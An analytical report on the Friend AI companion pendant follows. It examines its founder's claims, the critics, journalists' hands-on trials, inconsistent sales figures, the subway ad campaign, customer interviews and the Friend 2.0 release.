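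Schiffmann called the pendant a toy when questions became serious. Pierce asked more than once about the consequences of relationships with software, and Schiffmann finally said, "This is a toy." For GeekWire it was an "emotional toy". The critics had overreacted if he was selling only a toy, but he also made larger claims. In a January 2024 text message quoted by 404 Media, he wrote, "I will solve loneliness and anxiety in one product." Later, while the pendant was still unreleased, he said in The Spectator's *Can an AI friend solve the loneliness epidemic?* that he wanted to make an "Ozempic for loneliness", after the diabetes drug known for weight loss. Although a toy can comfort someone, a treatment for anxiety needs evidence that it works, and he offered none.

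The toy defense fits even worse with his talk of sentience, which extended to the pendants he planned to sell. He told Waite that a neglected one "might feel lonely". Either he was preparing to sell thousands of creatures he thought might have feelings, or he was encouraging owners to feel guilty for a reason he didn't believe.

Schiffmann told Roytburg that talking to a good enough version of the pendant would not be so different from talking to God, because it would be always present, highly intelligent and free of judgment. He thought that people were becoming less religious and more isolated, and that products like his would "step up to the plate" as therapist, priest, parent or friend. This is hard to reconcile with his promise that the pendant would only fill gaps, since priests and parents are people. A companion that never judges is also poorly suited to someone who wants to know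 what he did wrong in a breakup. *Cocky AI CEO Does Photoshoot in Front of His Subway Ads* (Tangermann, 2025) describes an interview Schiffmann gave The Atlantic more than a year later. In it, he said both that the pendant wasn't supposed to replace "any relationship in your life" and that the nearest equivalent was talking to a god.

Schiffmann dismissed the critics as "Twitter tech people" who were just "yappin'". This is partly fair, because people who post about gadgets on X may not be the people who would buy a companion. He told Fast Company Middle East that teenage girls and elderly people liked it most, though he gave no numbers, and he told Roytburg that a large part of the appeal was "just being able to yap". But an objection about bystanders is just as strong when it comes from someone who wouldn't buy the pendant.

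His remaining defense was that time would prove him right. "People underlyingly want this," he told Business Insider. As evidence he could point to Replika and Character.AI, which he described to Pierce as the only products "actually winning" with large language models, an odd claim given ChatGPT's success. The popularity of Replika and Character.AI showed that some people want a companion chatbot, but not that they would wear one in front of their friends. Most of the critics were asking whether such a product is good for people, and demand for it doesn't answer that.

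### Supporters and the undecided

Some people took Schiffmann's side. Posts on X called the pendant "genius", and Roytburg found another that likened him to Julius Caesar for putting up with his critics. Schiffmann had a statue of Caesar in his office.

Others were undecided. The software developer Manton Reece, in *Friend, an AI companion*, found it "too easy" to call such devices dystopian when people already spend many hours a day staring at screens alone. He thought that AI should not replace humans, but that some kind of AI companion was inevitable and might be healthier than an addiction to TikTok. He also liked the end of the launch video, which suggested to him that its makers knew the limits of their device, but he wasn't going to order one.

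Siegler liked the choice of text messages over a voice and wasn't willing to dismiss something that might help lonely people. He worried most about Schiffmann, whose answers to reporters suggested there were many things he hadn't thought through. Laptop Mag called the pendant creepy but thought a similar device could be useful to elderly or disabled people and those with depression or anxiety, especially if it could work without a phone. Even AppleInsider thought Friend's pendant could be a hit, partly because it cost less than its rivals.

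None of this shows how many people were for or against the pendant. Reporters picked a handful of posts from thousands, probably the funniest or angriest, and the users of one social network are a poor sample of the public. The posts can also be hard to classify. Business Insider illustrated the hostility with one that called the pendant "a product for losers, which is a totally valid market".

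## Did the device sold later match the video and the defences made for it?

The device mostly did not match the video or the defences made for it. Customers began receiving the pendant in the summer of 2025, about half a year late, and reporters who wore one found that it often missed or misunderstood what people said around it.

### Later, dearer and on another model

Schiffmann had planned to ship the first 30,000 pendants in January 2025. That month he postponed them to the third quarter, explaining that electronics can't go into production until the design is nearly finished, according to EMARKETER's *Friend delays flagship wearable, shifts focus away from web chatbots*. He kept to the new date. *How this tiny device became a symbol for the backlash against AI*, Duffy's report for CNN, puts the first deliveries in that summer. But some buyers waited much longer than planned. Shelf, an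 online magazine, reported that its chief executive ordered a pendant right after the launch video and waited more than a year for it. At the start of October, only about 1,000 of the 3,000 pendants sold had left the factory, according to Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti*.

The pendant's price rose from $99 at pre-order to $129 by the time it shipped, and Friend 2.0 costs $249. There was no subscription at launch, and in October 2025 Schiffmann was still only considering one. Popa reported that Friend 2.0 keeps its memories of the owner for 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month. Schiffmann had told Roytburg that he wanted more money because the pendant cost him "an unfathomable amount of money if you actually use the product", a cost the original offer had left out.

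The language model also changed. The pendant still ran on Claude in January 2025, but by October it was using Google's Gemini. Messages from Emily, Schiffmann's prototype, were therefore a poor guide for anyone who ordered after reading about them, because they came from a different model.

### Two weeks with Amber

Roytburg, who had interviewed Schiffmann for Fortune in 2024, wore a pendant for two weeks in 2025 and named its chatbot Amber. Schiffmann had told her that someone going through a breakup would pay any amount to talk it over with a friend that had been there. In *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about*, Roytburg (2025) writes that her partner broke up with her in a tense call while she was wearing the pendant. Afterward she found texts from Amber saying the vibe felt "really intense" and mentioning "so many wild fragments". When she asked for advice,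 Amber asked her to explain what had happened.

The phone call made this a hard test, because the microphone could pick up only Roytburg's half unless the call was on speaker. But many breakups happen by phone, and the pendant also did badly in other situations. Roytburg often had to press her lips to it and repeat herself two or three times, though she admits to being "a famous mutterer". Replies usually took 7 to 10 seconds. That was faster than the 10 to 20 seconds she had seen in 2024, so Schiffmann had kept his word about speed, but it was still slow for a conversation. Sometimes the pendant didn't reply at all, and sometimes it disconnected.

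The chatbot's memory was erratic. After about a week and a half, it forgot her name and apologized repeatedly for ever having called her Eva. She had told it her favorite color was green, but a few days later it described her as a "bright, happy yellow" person. But when she mentioned "that Irish guy" who had harassed her at a bar, it immediately recognized who she meant. At a comedy show, it also complimented the comedian's crowdwork.

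Nobody in the launch video has to repeat anything. The woman at lunch praises her falafel in an ordinary voice and the conversation continues. Roytburg cited a moment in the company's promotional films in which a girl drops a crumb on her pendant and says she got it messy, and the chatbot answers "yum". Amber's answer was more like "What? You dropped something?" The gap is about what one would expect, since a screenwriter knows what the character said and the language model has only a software transcript of a noisy recording. When most of the words are missing, "Everything alright?" is a safe reply, which probably explains why Amber sent it so often.

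The Shelf writer, who took over the chief executive's pendant for a week, complained instead that the chatbot, which the writer named Sue, was dull. It opened with "yo" and "sup", went back to those words soon after being told to stop, and met most remarks with something like "That's awesome". The app showed no battery level, so the writer had to ask the chatbot, and after three such questions in two days it replied, "Wow, you ask that a lot." The writer also found that it responded only when addressed, which contradicts both the company's description and Roytburg's experience of constant interruptions. This may be because the writer, embarrassed by the pendant, kept it under a shirt, where the microphone would have picked up less.

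Duffy's trial went somewhat better. Her chatbot couldn't help much with planning a trip because it couldn't look anything up online. But days after she mentioned interviewing Schiffmann, it asked how her report was going, which is close to what he had promised in 2024. All three accounts come from journalists who wore the pendant to write about it, and none wore it long enough to grow attached to it.

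Schiffmann didn't dispute Roytburg's complaints and answered nearly all of them with "We're working on it." He also told her that after users complained, he had "lobotomized" the chatbot's personality, which he had modeled on his own. Two reviewers at Wired had found an earlier version snarky and surprisingly argumentative, according to *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup’s Million-Dollar Ad Campaign* (Dupré, 2025).

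This makes his 2024 answer about flattery more credible. He had said that nobody wants a yes man, and he apparently did release a chatbot that disagreed with people. He made it milder after users complained. A company that needs its customers to keep talking to its product will have trouble resisting such complaints.

### Other people in the room

The tests also provided concrete examples to support the objection about bystanders. While a friend was telling Roytburg about work, her phone showed a text from Amber: "Sounds like quite the situation with this manager and VP!" The friend's account of the office had gone to a server, and a comment on it had come back. At a Shelf party, a guest told the writer that they had wanted "to know more about you" until the pendant came out. One guest's reaction is weak evidence, but it fits Register's suggestion that people might say less around a chatbot.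 Duffy felt uncomfortable wearing hers among people who hadn't agreed to it.

At its 2024 launch, the company said it would keep no audio or transcripts beyond the context window, but its 2025 terms let it collect audio, video, facial and voice data and use them to train AI. Schiffmann told Roytburg that the company wasn't doing this training "yet" and that he had written the terms broadly so he wouldn't have to keep editing them. Under the terms, buyers also gave up the right to jury trials and class actions.

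He had a better answer on stored memories. He compared the pendant to a YubiKey, a small physical key for logging in to accounts, and said that the encryption key is stored inside the pendant, so smashing it makes the data permanently unreadable. That protects the owner, who can also stop the recording by closing the app, but a stranger at the next table can't do either.

### How many people bought one

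Almost all the sales figures trace back to Schiffmann, and they don't agree. Some of the lower ones appear in Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup ‘Friend’ Pivots to Website*. The highest appears in promotional material, including *Purchasing the Zeitgeist* (2025), from Outfront, the company that sold him his subway advertisements.

| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 434 pendants activated | Gizmodo |
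| 1 October 2025 | About 3,000 sold and 1,000 shipped, for $348,000 | Roytburg |
| Autumn 2025 | About 1,000 sold | Protos |
| 20 November 2025 | 400 sold per week after the July release | Outfront, citing Adweek |
| Late 2025 | About 5,000 sold | Duffy |
| Undated | 200,000 people bought one | Outfront, citing a Cosmopolitan headline |

The figures conflict partly because they measure different things. A pendant counted as activated once its owner had sent it one message. Schiffmann later put activations at "closer to 1,000", and Protos may have mistaken that number, or the number shipped, for sales.

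The 200,000 figure is almost certainly a mistake. Schiffmann closed the company's web chatbot in January 2025, saying that digital chatbots and physical companions don't mix. That autumn, he opened a free chatbot on the website and announced 200,000 users. When someone on X objected that sending "Hi" didn't make him a user, Schiffmann replied, "You have created a friend and have made a memory."

The figure of 3,000 is the most believable for the start of October because it fits the revenue: 1,300 orders at $99 and 1,700 at $129 would total exactly $348,000. That split is a guess, but it would mean roughly one early order for every 18,000 views of the launch video on X. Even 5,000 is a sixth of the first batch he had planned.

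### Was the provocation planned?

In 2024 Schiffmann told Business Insider that the reaction to the launch video was not what he had expected. A year later he spent about $1 million on more than 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway, mostly white posters showing the pendant and a line such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans." Riders covered them in graffiti. One wrote "AI wouldn't care if you lived or died" and another wrote "go make real friends".

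This time he said he had wanted the reaction. He told the trade magazine Adweek, in a remark Dupré quotes, that he knew New Yorkers hated AI and had bought so many advertisements, with so much blank space in each, "so that they would socially comment on the topic".

The ads do have white space, but many advertisers use it, and he gave this explanation after the graffiti had appeared. According to The Star's *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025), a month passed between the first posters and his first post on X about the reaction. He was also less definite with Roytburg than with Adweek, telling her, "I wasn't sure it would happen." In the same interview he complained that he was sick of hearing the words *Black Mirror* and that people didn't realize he was selling a real product, which would have bothered him less if he had planned to be hated.

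Schiffmann probably expected hostility in 2025 because he had seen it in 2024, along with the attention it brought, and he left room for it on the posters. His later remarks make this sound more planned than it probably was. Nothing suggests that he planned the mockery of the launch video.

The campaign worked as publicity. His post about it drew more than 25 million views, slightly more than the launch video had. Outfront, which has an interest in the campaign looking successful, credits the press coverage with pushing the company past 200,000 users, but those were people trying a free website. Sales of the pendant rose from about 3,000 at the start of October to about 5,000 late in the year. The extra 2,000 would have brought in about $258,000, roughly a quarter of what the subway advertisements cost. At the earlier rate of 400 a week, he could have sold them in five weeks without the advertisements.

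### The user interviews and loneliness

Schiffmann told Duffy that his customers were not "anti-social people sitting in a basement". The company then began publishing interviews with customers, and many viewers thought they fit that description. The first interview, released in late January 2026, features Micah, a boy who says he "doesn't fit in". His parents bought him a pendant, and its chatbot, Jackson, never judges him.

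The third interview had more than 8.5 million views on X in under two days, according to The Daily Dot's *Horror story in the making*. A woman asks her chatbot, Vector, whether it remembers her telling it about suicidal thoughts, and calls the chatbot her "first anchor back into reality". She finds talking to people tiring and worries about burdening them. She then has a seizure in a parking lot, and the company kept the footage, along with shots of her injured in the hospital and still talking about the pendant. Viewers again brought up *Black Mirror*. One called the film "one of the bleakest things I've seen" and asked how it was supposed to advertise anything.

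The woman's account deserves more weight than most of the replies gave it, because she says the chatbot helped her at a dangerous time. But the company chose her and edited what she said, and one grateful customer can't show what the pendant does for lonely people in general. The interviews do undercut Schiffmann's 2024 description of an AI as one of five close friends. The woman appears to rely on Vector because human company is hard for her, and so depends on it much more than someone who uses it only while friends are asleep.

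Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a center for responsible technology at Brown University, told Roytburg that companies were rushing out "intimacy machines" with no evidence that they were safe or even helpful. He compared the pendant to the radium jewelry of the early twentieth century, which people wore for their health before anyone understood the danger. The comparison is harsh, since nobody has shown comparable harm from the pendant, but he is right that Schiffmann was selling a remedy for loneliness without testing it.

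Research on ordinary chatbots gives some reason for caution. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarizes studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which found that most people don't form emotional relationships with ChatGPT. Among the minority who do, heavy use was associated with loneliness, less socializing and emotional dependence. This doesn't show which came first, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. People also open ChatGPT when they want it, while the pendant listens all day and sends unprompted messages. That might make dependence worse, or owners might tire of the pendant within a week, as the Shelf writer did.

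### Friend 2.0

Schiffmann released Friend 2.0 on 30 July 2026, two years to the day after the launch video. The new pendant speaks its replies aloud, a feature he had called "stupid" in 2024. Each pendant gets a random voice and personality during setup, and the owner can't change either, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026).

The new film is gloomier than the 2024 video, with grainy sepia footage and morose music. *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) describes a young woman on her bed who admits that she keeps thinking about another woman, and the pendant tells her, "It's not bad to be gay." A young man leaning on his car on a hillside worries about his career as a film director. The wearers in the 2024 video chatted about falafel and a video game. Wright thought the new conversations belonged in therapy or a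 diary, and they make Schiffmann's old defense that the pendant is a toy harder to accept.

On its website the company now pledges that "no friend will receive an update intended to erase its identity". That seems to rule out toning down the chatbot's personality, as Schiffmann did in 2025. But the pledge is hard to reconcile with the new subscription, which the company charges for to stop the companion losing its memories of its owner after 30 days. A companion that loses those memories has lost a good part of whatever identity it had. According to Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, the price and the fee would be a hard sell, but a friend who forgets you every 30 days might be worse.

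Popa wrote that the objections about privacy and dependence had not changed and had "just got louder". The pendant's speaker does change the privacy objection a little, because people nearby can now hear that someone is wearing a chatbot, which they couldn't tell from silent texts. But the microphone has already picked them up by the time the pendant speaks.
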